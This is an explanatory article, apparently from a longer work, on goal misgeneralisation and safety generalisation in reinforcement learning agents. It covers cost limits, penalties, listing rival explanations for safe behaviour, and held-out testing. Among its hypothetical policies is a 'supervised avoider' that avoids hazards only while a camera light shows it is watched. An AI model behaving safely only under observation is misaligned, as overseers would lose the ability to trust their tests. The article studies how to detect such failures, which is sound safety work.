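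Ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy goal even when several percent of its training levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one game, a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies in the top left corner, so the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Training on randomly drawn levels kept producing agents that headed for the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. A game with keys and chests needed about the same share. In the third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in their coin game, but they didn't try smaller shares. A designer therefore can't assume that including a few unusual levels will be enough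 to teach the intended goal.

If training contains no distinguishing levels, better optimisation doesn't help, because $\alpha$ is 0 and the theorem holds with a tolerance of 0, much as in Friedl and colleagues' lemma.

### The same argument for a cost limit

A separate cost signal doesn't solve this problem, because the cost limit also applies to an average over training levels. If the hazard is in the top row in 1% of the corridor's training levels, the route follower's expected cost is 0.01 hazard entries per episode, which is within a limit of 0.02. In deployment, its expected cost is 0.9, or 45 times the limit.

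The reward also exerts less pressure than before. With the −30 moved from the reward to the cost, the route follower earns 40 on every level, only 0.12 less than the best policy within the cost limit. That policy gains an average of 0.04 by taking the straight path whenever the hazard is in the top row. It gains another 0.08 by using its full cost allowance to cross the hazard in 2% of episodes. The route follower enters the hazard half as often during training.

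A limit of zero would rule out the route follower, but only if training measured the cost over enough episodes to include the 1% of levels where it fails.

### A penalty is a price

An agent that takes whichever route scores more loses no reward in training, whatever the tolerance. Its behaviour is exactly optimal for the reward on every level, including those where the detour is longer than 36 steps and it walks into the hazard. The −30 penalty determines how many extra steps the agent will take to avoid entering the hazard once, whereas a constraint would have no such limit.

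Robotics has close counterparts of the corridor. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm moves its tip to a goal among pillars that it can pass through in simulation. By default, the penalty is 0.05 for every step, plus 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, so the direct penalty for a step inside a pillar equals the time penalty for four steps. According to the paper, the policy has to trade path length against safety. The designers let the arm continue after a collision because, in early runs where collisions ended the episode, the version without their extra safety term ended up colliding every time.

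*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions described in enough detail for the calculation gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

They then asked how often a car could crash before driving earned no more than staying parked. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, and write $G$ for the return of a trip. The break-even point satisfies

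$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

For example, if a successful trip earns 10, a crash −90 and staying parked 0, then $p$ is 0.9 and the car breaks even with nine successful trips for every crash. None of the nine reward functions set the break-even point as high as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers before staying parked became the better choice. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

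A car trained on such a reward would not necessarily crash that often. Crashing still loses reward, so where safe driving is easy, a competent agent will drive safely and its record will look good. The size of the crash penalty matters when safe driving becomes slow or difficult.

### Why not set the price very high?

The obvious reply is to make the penalty for failure so large that no reward could outweigh it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is always enough if failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable. With any penalty above some threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and earns as much reward as any safe policy could.

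Within a given environment, a penalty can have the same effect as a constraint. In the corridor, a penalty of $p$ keeps an optimal agent out of the hazard as long as the detour is shorter than $p + 6$ steps. A penalty of 3,000 would be enough for any detour a designer is likely to build.

The minimum penalty needed to keep an agent from failing depends on the rewards on offer, the dynamics of the environment and the agent's discount factor $\gamma$. Massiani and colleagues' formula divides by $\gamma^{T}$, where $T$ is the longest time between failure becoming unavoidable and the failure itself. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $T$ = 50 steps, that factor alone multiplies the necessary penalty by about 194. They note that computing the minimum penalty is often impossible. A penalty that exceeds the minimum on the training levels may be too small on others.

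Large penalties also make training harder, as Ray and colleagues warned. In *OptLayer* (2017), a simulated agent had to reach a target near an obstacle. With a collision penalty of 20, it never learned to avoid the obstacle, because the best strategy was to rush to the target and risk hitting the obstacle, which started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less but also explored less. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports an even narrower range of workable penalties in one simulated task. Agents trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 violated the safety constraint heavily, and those trained with a coefficient of 5 never learned to earn any reward. According to *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), agents need a larger coefficient in tasks that offer more reward, and the reward an agent earns also rises during training.

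Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. That could solve the training problem, but it wouldn't show that the agent had learned the final penalty, because the best route on the corridor's training levels is the same whether the penalty is 30 or 3,000. The weight the agent gives to collisions may differ from the penalty the designer chose, and we can detect the difference only on levels where the two would lead to different actions.

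### The multiplier as an exchange rate

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement, as raising a stated limit does, but it can look like routine tuning. They also show that a coefficient controls the outcome poorly. In a classification task that required an average predicted probability of 70%, none of 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target, while the Lagrangian method hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes.

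The Lagrangian method enforces a cost limit by subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the result is a weighted sum of rewards. The right weights depend on how the environment behaves, which in practice means how the training environment behaves.

Suppose the corridor comes in two versions, one with the usual ten-step detour and one with a 20-step detour. Avoiding the hazard takes four extra steps in the first and 14 in the second. The limit is 0.1 hazard entries per episode. If 20% of training levels have the long detour, an agent that crossed the hazard on all of them would exceed the limit, so $\lambda$ has to rise to 14. If only 5% have the long detour, the agent can cross on all of them and stay within the limit, so $\lambda$ settles around 4. The limit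 is the same in both cases, but the second agent learned under a penalty per hazard entry that was less than a third as large. If half of the levels in deployment have the long detour, the second agent will enter the hazard in more than half of its episodes.

A limit of zero does not make the penalty infinite either. *SB-TRPO* (2025) observes that under a zero limit the multiplier can only increase, so results depend heavily on its starting value. In the corridor, the multiplier started at 0 and stopped at 4 or 5. If it had started at 100, it would have stayed there, because the agent would never have entered the hazard. The two agents would have identical training records but very different penalties for entering the hazard.

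When the limit is above zero, even the correct multiplier may not determine what the agent does. With $\lambda$ at exactly 4 in the original corridor, the direct path and the detour are worth the same, so an agent that always crosses scores as well as one that never does. Massiani and colleagues give a two-action example of the same tie and conclude that some optimal solutions of the penalised problem violate the limit while others are needlessly cautious.

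Calvo-Fullana and colleagues studied an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and proved that no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to do so. They instead train the agent with many different weightings and keep updating the weighting while the agent is in use. Under certain assumptions, the agent then meets both requirements in the long run.

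Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to new tasks. Their agent predicts the immediate cost of each action and becomes less likely to choose actions with high predicted costs as the multiplier $\lambda$ rises. The multiplier starts at zero and increases after every episode that exceeds the budget. In five simulated environments, this adjustment lowered the average cost compared with the same kind of agent without it, but also lowered the final return in four of them.

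Adjusting $\lambda$ can correct a weight on cost relative to reward that no longer suits the environment, but only after the agent has exceeded its cost budget. The adjustment also depends on the predicted costs. If the predictor had learned that only the middle row is dangerous, it would predict zero cost for a hazard in the top row, and the penalty would stay at zero however large $\lambda$ became.

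### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem, like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, proves that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model which solutions training tends to produce. When the route follower is within the tolerance, the hazard avoider is too.

However, the choice between them is partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that the goals over 100 maze agents pursued outside training varied in regular ways with what they had trained on and in which order. Someone who knew those patterns for a given training method could predict more than the theorem alone allows.

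Making $\alpha$ larger than $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee safety either, because it rules out only policies that lose the full range of returns on every distinguishing level. A policy's average loss of return is the share of such levels multiplied by its loss on each. With a hazard penalty of 5, the route follower would lose 9 points on each level with the hazard in the top row, so if these levels made up 3% of training, its average loss would be only 0.27 points. With a penalty of 3,000, it would lose 3,004 points on each, and even at a 1% share its average loss would be about 30 points, which would be hard to miss. Large penalties therefore make such a policy easier to detect, but only if training includes some distinguishing levels.

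More levels that distinguish the policies would help, and a companion theorem shows that, under ideal conditions, concentrating training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short would rule out this failure. Both remedies assume that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels. This holds for the route follower, since the reward favours the straight path when the hazard is in the top row, but not for the agent that crosses the hazard whenever the penalty is smaller than the reward lost by a detour. If the designer added levels with a 40-step detour and kept the penalty at 30, training would teach even the hazard avoider to cross.

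## Listing what else could explain the safe behaviour

Before adding levels that distinguish the constraint from rival policies, a designer has to know what those policies are. The training levels are the best place to look, because a rival policy can behave safely throughout training only if it relies on something that stayed the same, or nearly the same, across those levels.

### From training levels to rival policies

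The first step is to list every feature in the training levels that correlates with hazards or safe routes. Suppose the corridor agent sees a picture of the grid that shows the hazard as a red cell marked with a cross, along with the light of a camera watching the grid. For each feature, the second step is to write a policy that relies on it and still does well in training. The third is to find a level where that policy and the hazard avoider would act differently.

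| Feature | In every training level | Rival policy | Where it differs from the hazard avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The hazard is in the middle row | Always take the top row | Hazard in the top row |
| Colour | The hazard is red | Avoid red cells | Blue hazard |
| Timing | The agent finishes in ten steps | Avoid hazards for the first ten steps | Wider grid |
| Dynamics | The hazard stays still | Avoid the cell where the hazard was at the start | Hazard that moves |
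| Price | Avoiding the hazard takes four extra steps | Take whichever route scores more | Large bonus past the hazard |
| Supervision | The camera light is on | Avoid hazards only while the light is on | Light off |

The first and fifth policies are the route follower and the price payer. The second and sixth are new, and we call them the *colour avoider* and the *supervised avoider*. When the light is off, the supervised avoider takes the shortest path.

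Some candidates can be ruled out immediately because they fail in training. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* rules out "collect apples" and "collect shields" this way for Shah and colleagues' game with apples, shields and monsters, and keeps three goals that might not fail. One of the three, which is easy to overlook, is to collect exactly five shields and then apples. It works because the game starts with five monsters.

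The picture must also include enough information for an agent to follow the intended policy. If colour were the only visible sign of a hazard, no agent could recognise a blue one, and walking into it would be a failure of capability. The cross makes the test fair by giving the agent another way to recognise hazards. But it also adds another possible explanation for the safe behaviour, that the agent has learned to avoid crosses, and the designer has to decide whether the cross is part of what makes a cell a hazard.

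Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds many features fixed, such as the absence of a major war and the price of clean water. Such features are easy to miss, and a designer can't list them all, but can list those likely to change in deployment. Training on a single layout is an extreme case. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that trains on one grid and is then tested with obstacles across its usual path and a gate that stays closed until the third step. The gate was open throughout training, so the test changes when the agent's way is blocked as well as where.

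A designer who suspects that an agent relies on a certain feature can check whether that feature is enough to succeed in training by letting an agent see nothing else. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game that rewards the agent for moving right. A map of the pixels that most affected the agent's choices highlighted the on-screen timer, clouds and other background that scrolls as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the target training score of 5,000. When they blacked out that part of the screen during training, average scores on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

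### A table of predictions

After listing the rival explanations, the designer can predict what the agent would do on each test level under each explanation, before running any tests. The next table gives these predictions for five of the corridor agents, all of which take the top row on the training levels.

| Test level | Hazard avoider | Route follower | Price payer | Colour avoider | Supervised avoider |
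|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the top row | Middle row | Top row, enters hazard | Middle row | Middle row | Middle row |
| Blue hazard | Top row | Top row | Top row | Middle row, enters hazard | Top row |
| Harmless red cell instead of the hazard | Middle row | Top row | Middle row | Top row | Middle row |
| 100-point bonus past the hazard | Top row | Top row | Middle row, enters hazard | Top row | Top row |
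| Camera light off | Top row | Top row | Top row | Top row | Middle row, enters hazard |

Any four of these levels that include the last two are enough to tell the five agents apart. No three are enough, because only the bonus separates the price payer from the hazard avoider, and only the light separates the supervised avoider from the hazard avoider.

None of the agents enters a hazard on the level with the harmless red cell, so counting hazard entries there would not tell them apart. Their routes still reveal the route follower and the colour avoider, which both make a pointless detour. A test like this is useful where entering a hazard would do serious damage, because it can reveal a bad policy without an accident.

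On the bonus level, by contrast, the count of hazard entries is essential. The price payer scores 114 and the hazard avoider only 40, so the training reward would rank the less safe agent higher.

An agent that can take either of two routes in each of five levels has 32 possible patterns of behaviour, and the table accounts for five of them. If the agent produces one of the other 27, the right explanation is not on the list.

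### Position

Most of the evidence on which regularities agents learn comes from games in which the agent looks for something. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, the agent's only reward is 10 points for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent generally still ran there after the researchers moved the coin.

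An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes by chance. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible, and found that their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one. The coin may therefore have influenced them somewhat, though much less than the end of the level did. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to make the failure much rarer, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced it further.

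Similarly, in their cheese maze, an agent trained with the cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at that corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 cells. The agents relied on location unless the region was quite large, even when going to the corner didn't always lead to the cheese. The list should therefore include regularities that hold in most training levels as well as those that hold in all of them.

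The regularity can also be a means to the goal, like the keys in the keys-and-chests game. In Langosco and colleagues' version, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It occasionally got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained to survive monsters made a similar mistake with its shields.

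"Go to the end of the level" was too coarse a description of what the coin agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, peaking just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas an actor that followed the critic's estimate would have stopped just before it.

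The actor had therefore learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward was for the coin. An actor and critic could also learn different things about a hazard. The critic might give low values to cells next to it while the actor just repeats a route, and a designer who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent recognises the danger.

### Colour, shape and what the agent receives

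In another version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't find it by learning a fixed position. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. In the 102 cases where the red line didn't block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It had probably learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

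In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to investigate this result. They found that the game shrinks each picture of the original mazes before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent often chose the gem in mazes where it couldn't see the line.

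They then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and its training levels.

The likely explanation is that digital images store red, green and blue in separate channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either of those channels. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect a yellow gem and a red line, but not a green line. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines explained only 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only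 one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why.

In the corridor, then, "avoids red cells" is a loose description. An agent that detects hazards by their red-channel values may also avoid yellow and white cells, which have high red values too, and walk into a blue hazard. The designer should describe each rival explanation in terms of the numbers the agent receives, and check that preprocessing doesn't remove the hazard from the image.

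Differences between seeds also limit what the audit can establish. Among 512 agents trained in the same way on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. Tests on ten agents from a training process could easily miss such a case. The same list of rival explanations applies to every agent from a training process, but the tests have to be run on the particular agent that someone intends to use.

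### Agents that follow more than one rule

The prediction table assumes that each agent follows a single rule. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained with the cheese in a five-by-five region in the corner. They selected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and headed for the corner in others.

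The researchers listed 11 features of the mazes, mostly distances between landmarks, and tested how well each one predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, and only six of the features did better. A combination of three was right 82.4% of the time: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the cheese to the fork. An agent that wanted the cheese and planned well would generally care only about the walking distance. This agent also seemed drawn to cheese that was close in a straight line.

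Several of the features were near duplicates, which can make such an analysis misleading. When Mini and colleagues used all six at once, one measure of the distance between the cheese and the corner seemed to attract the agent and another seemed to repel it. They kept only the three features whose effect never changed direction over 2,000 repetitions. Hazard features overlap too. If every red cell in a set of test levels is also in the middle row, no analysis of those levels can separate colour from position, so the designer has to change one while holding the other fixed.

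A hazard-avoiding agent could combine rules in the same way, for example by steering around nearby hazards and following its usual route when hazards are far away. Among levels with a hazard in the top row, it would behave like the hazard avoider on some and like the route follower on others. An evaluator who used only one run per row of the table would misclassify it.

### What training methods tend to favour

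Several solutions usually fit the training levels equally well, and which one the agent learns depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method and network to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that use simpler features than the intended one, or that provide feedback more often. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests why agents might favour simpler goals. A simple goal may fix fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. The post presents this as a guess, without experiments, and a commenter replied that the order in which the agent learns things may matter more.

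Some experiments with image classifiers fit both ideas. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that networks relied on a low-level cue when a more abstract one was equally available. The networks needed far more passes through the data to learn the abstract cue by itself. When the low-level cue became unreliable, they used the abstract one as well.

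*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found a similar order of preference among cues that all predicted the right answer. Colour was a strong cue in pictures of simple shapes, and when the researchers removed it, the networks relied on size. A designer who varies the hazard's colour in training may therefore get an agent that relies on the next easiest feature.

### Predicting goals from training history

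Brown and Young tested how predictable such tendencies are in reinforcement learning. They trained 108 agents to reach an object in randomly generated mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including objects with a new colour or shape, and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

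Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure also covers agents from a larger set that trained with distracting objects present. It measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its others, but doesn't measure how well its training predicts them.

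The agents' choices depended on training in regular ways. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents that had trained on two objects continued to value features of the first, even when the second didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features.

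Brown and Young's method for predicting these effects, called latent policy gradients, simulates training on a tiny model of the agent. The model replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $w$. An object is a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape. Its value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $S$ is a ten-by-ten matrix shared by all agents. It represents how readily they learn to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. If a maze contains objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

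$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The simulation starts with all ten numbers equal. In a maze with only the training goal, the probability of reaching it is $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$. The method adjusts $w$ in 100 small steps to increase

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p),$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so the second term keeps $p$ below 1. The slope of $J$ with respect to $w$ is

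$$(1 - \tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi,$$

which is zero once $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. If there is a second training stage, the simulation carries on with the new goal from wherever the first stage left $w$. Finally, Brown and Young chose $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value, 57 numbers in all, to make the predictions match the agents' observed choices as closely as possible.

The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the value of a training goal levels off at about 1.43, or an 81% chance of reaching it. Suppose an agent trains on a red cross, with all values starting at zero for simplicity and each stage running until the value levels off. The fitted matrix gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red diamond 0.42. The agent should choose the blue cross in about 62% of the episodes in which it reaches either, so shape affects its choice more than colour does.

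Now suppose training starts with a red diamond. The red cross then begins the second stage with a value of 0.60 because it is red, so less is left to learn in that stage. The cross shape ends up contributing 0.36 to the value of the red cross, compared with 0.97 without the first stage, and red contributes 1.07 instead of 0.47. Brown and Young saw the same pattern in the real agents.

Across the 298 agents in the larger set, the method predicted the preferred object from training history in 87.71% of clear cases when "neither" counted as a possible outcome, and in 79.03% when only the two objects counted. A version that used only the last training stage reached 77.28% and 71.69%, respectively. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

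These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the method. However, when they tested it on training histories left out of the fitting, its average prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Guessing that all outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.368. When fitted only to single-stage agents, the method also predicted two-stage agents much better than guessing did, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378.

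### Ranking the rivals

A designer can't test every rival equally thoroughly, so it helps to decide which to test first. These results suggest starting with rivals that rely on something easy to perceive, earn reward in every episode and have few exceptions in training. The route follower comes first by this standard because it doesn't need to perceive the hazard. The colour avoider comes next if red stands out in the picture.

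The agent may avoid violations only when the −30 penalty outweighs the reward it would gain. This explanation also belongs near the top of the list, because such a policy is already optimal under that penalty and training on more varied levels would not correct it.

The likelihood of the supervised avoider is harder to judge because it depends on whether the camera light was ever off during training. If the light was always on, it carried no information about which action would earn more reward, so the agent had little reason to learn to use it. But if the light was sometimes off and the agent then escaped the penalty, ignoring hazards in those episodes earned more reward, and the supervised avoider becomes one of the most likely alternative explanations. Leike and colleagues' test world with the part-time supervisor has this second structure.

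The designer should also look at the agent's earlier training. Brown and Young's results suggest that an agent trained first on red hazards and later on hazards of several colours might still react most strongly to red ones. The designer could not predict this from the levels in the last stage alone.

Preferences measured with the same network, the same observations and several random seeds are a much better guide than general rules such as "colour beats shape". Langosco and colleagues' agents seemed to prefer colour and Brown and Young's mostly preferred shape, although both groups trained image-processing networks with the same type of algorithm. One possible reason is the choice of colours. Langosco and colleagues' yellow gem shared the red channel with the alternative object, while Brown and Young used red, green and blue, which each have their own channel. Brown and Young also trained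 each agent with only one seed, and in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, changing only the seed could reverse a preference.

A low rank is a reason to test a rival explanation later, but not enough to rule it out. The ranking should also account for how much harm the agent would do if each explanation were true. It may be worth testing whether the agent drops all caution when nobody is watching, even if that is unlikely, because ordinary supervised tests will never reveal it.

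### Hazards are different from goals

These experiments all involve things the agent seeks, and hazards may not follow the same patterns. Training gives less evidence about a prohibition than about a goal, especially once the agent has found a safe route. It then stops touching hazards and gets little more evidence about what makes a cell dangerous, while every episode rewards the route. This would make the agent even more likely to learn only the route than the coin and cheese experiments suggest, but none of them tested this.

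An agent may avoid something even without safety training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object accidentally steps on another about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line in more than 80% of episodes. These agents seemed to be steering around the other line, perhaps because they took it for a wall, although nothing in their training had penalised it.

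### What the list will miss

Researchers' lists of possible explanations were incomplete even in settings much simpler than a real deployment. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* considered ethnicity, gender and age as cues in photographs of faces. None fully explained the classifiers' perfect accuracy, so the networks had probably found another cue. Mini and colleagues' three features left nearly a fifth of the maze agent's choices unexplained. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents followed an unidentified cue when both objects were invisible, ending episodes in about 38 steps, compared with 96 for random movement.

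Unexpected results are the best source of new entries. Suppose a corridor agent takes the top row both when the hazard is blue and when a harmless red cell replaces it, but switches to the middle row when the hazard moves to the top. No agent in the table behaves this way, but one that avoids anything brightly coloured would. The designer can add that explanation to the list and test it with a harmless blue cell.

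This can reveal an explanation missing from the list only if that explanation predicts different behaviour from all the listed ones. The agent that mistakes hazards for walls could go unnoticed, because it could match the hazard avoider in every row of the table.

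## Testing on environments the agent has not seen

Testing an agent on new levels can reveal failures that nobody predicted, because the designer does not have to list possible explanations for the agent's behaviour beforehand. The designer trains the agent on some levels, holds out others, and measures how often the agent enters hazards on each set. The difference between the two rates is the safety generalisation gap.

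### Choosing which levels to hold out

The simplest approach is to draw all the levels from one distribution and set some aside at random before training. This can catch memorisation, because a corridor agent that had stored a separate route for each of four hazard positions might walk into a hazard in a fifth position. But the route follower would pass, because the hazard in the held-out level would still be in the middle row. To catch the route follower, the designer has to hold out levels that differ systematically from all the training levels, such as levels with the hazard in the top row.

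If the agent stays safe on randomly chosen levels, that suggests it will stay safe on more levels of the same kind, while staying safe on levels with the hazard in a new row suggests that its safety doesn't depend on the row.

Held-out levels lose their value as a test once the designer uses them to make choices. Suppose a designer trains 100 agents that each enter a hazard on 1% of levels, then tests them all on 300 held-out levels. About five of the agents will avoid the hazard on all 300 by luck. If the designer picks one of the five, its clean record is no evidence that it is safer than the other 99. On 300 new levels, it would have a 95% chance of entering a hazard at least once. The same problem builds up if the designer keeps retraining an agent and testing it on the same levels, so the final test needs levels that played no part in earlier decisions.

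### What to count

Average return is a poor measure of safety on new levels because it doesn't separate entering a hazard from failing harmlessly. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in small grids with 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for entering lava and 0 for running out of time. An agent that reaches the goal in 80% of grids and enters the lava in the rest averages 0.6, the same as an agent that reaches the goal in 60% and runs out of time in the rest.

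Kenton and colleagues reported the share of grids the agent solved and the share in which it ended in lava as separate figures, and treated running out of time as an acceptable failure. In the platform game they used next, the agent lost 5 points whether it ended in lava or ran out of time, so its return did not distinguish the two failures.

The lava world of Leike and colleagues is hard to interpret for the same reason. After training on a single layout, their two algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points on layouts where the bridge across the lava was one cell higher or lower. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. An episode at the wall costs 1 point a step for 100 steps, a total of −100, and does no damage. The averages show that the agents failed, but not how often they entered the lava. (The learning curves in the same paper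 also leave out the worst quarter of training runs. That makes it easier to compare algorithms, but anyone judging safety would want to see those runs.)

Counting only hazard entries has the opposite fault, since an agent that never moves has a perfect record. The designer needs at least three numbers: how often the agent reached the goal safely, how often it entered a hazard, and how often it did neither. In the corridor, an agent can enter the hazard and still reach the goal, so it is worth counting those episodes separately from the ones in which it entered the hazard and did not reach the goal.

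### Ruling out incompetence

An agent may enter hazards on new levels because it cannot find its way through them. The designer can check this by testing it on new levels with no hazard near its route. Suppose the agent reaches the goal by a short path on 95% of those levels, but enters the hazard on 40% of the levels where one blocks its way. Then its navigation has carried over to new levels but its hazard avoidance has not. If it reached the goal on only 30% of the levels with no hazard near its route, a general failure to handle new levels could explain the hazard entries too.

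It also helps to compare the agent with one that ignores hazards. That agent would enter the hazard on five of the 14 corridor levels, while the route follower would enter it on nine. A confused agent would be unlikely to do much worse than one that ignores hazards, so a result like this suggests that the agent is skilfully following something that happens to lead it into the hazard.

### Lava in unseen grids

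Kenton and colleagues used five-by-five grids, each with one lava cell, one goal and some walls. In one version the agent saw the whole map, and in the other it saw only the three-by-three area around it and uncovered the rest as it moved. The basic agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Each network trained for a million episodes on a fixed set of grids, then had one attempt at each new grid with no further learning.

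Kenton and colleagues found that agents could perform perfectly on their training grids and still enter the lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. When the basic agent failed to reach the goal, it often entered the lava instead of running out of time. Agents that saw the whole map solved more of the new grids than agents with a restricted view, but entered the lava about as often.

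This was a mild test, because the new grids came from the same distribution as the training grids, and lava looked and worked the same in all of them. Part of the explanation may be the type of network, which received the picture as one long list of numbers. Such a network has no built-in tendency to treat a lava cell in one place like a lava cell in another, so it has to learn about each position from examples.

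The researchers tried two main remedies. One was an ensemble, in which nine separately trained networks each estimate the value of every action and the agent acts on the average. In one of the paper's example grids, a step to the left leads into the lava. One network gives that step the highest value, but it does not have the highest average across all nine.

The other remedy was a blocker, a classifier trained after the agent. Its training data were all the actions the agent had taken in training, each labeled by whether it led into the lava. If the blocker classified the agent's chosen action as dangerous, the agent tried its next best action, and the episode ended if no acceptable action remained.

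Both remedies significantly reduced lava entries, even with few training grids. However, with more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker solved fewer new grids than the basic agent did, probably because the blocker also rejected safe actions.

Both remedies use only what the training grids contain. Averaging nine networks cancels mistakes that only a few of them make, but not mistakes they all share. In the corridor, nine networks that had learned only the route would all choose the top row, and a blocker trained on hazards only in the middle row might not stop them from entering a hazard in the top row.

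### Why the remedies failed in CoinRun

The next experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava, and trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They then combined the five agents trained on each set, either by majority vote or by averaging their preferences over actions. The combined agents fell into the lava slightly less often than a single agent when trained on 10 levels, and about as often when trained on more.

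One likely reason is that a dangerous action takes longer to cause harm in CoinRun. A jump there can take about five steps to land, and the agent cannot change where it lands once it is in the air, whereas in the grids an agent enters the lava one step after choosing a dangerous action. The researchers wrote on the blog of their research group, OATML, that they suspected combining agents also made the behaviour less coherent. For example, if some agents would jump early and others late, successive votes might mix the two plans and produce a jump that none of the agents would have made. They did not test this explanation separately.

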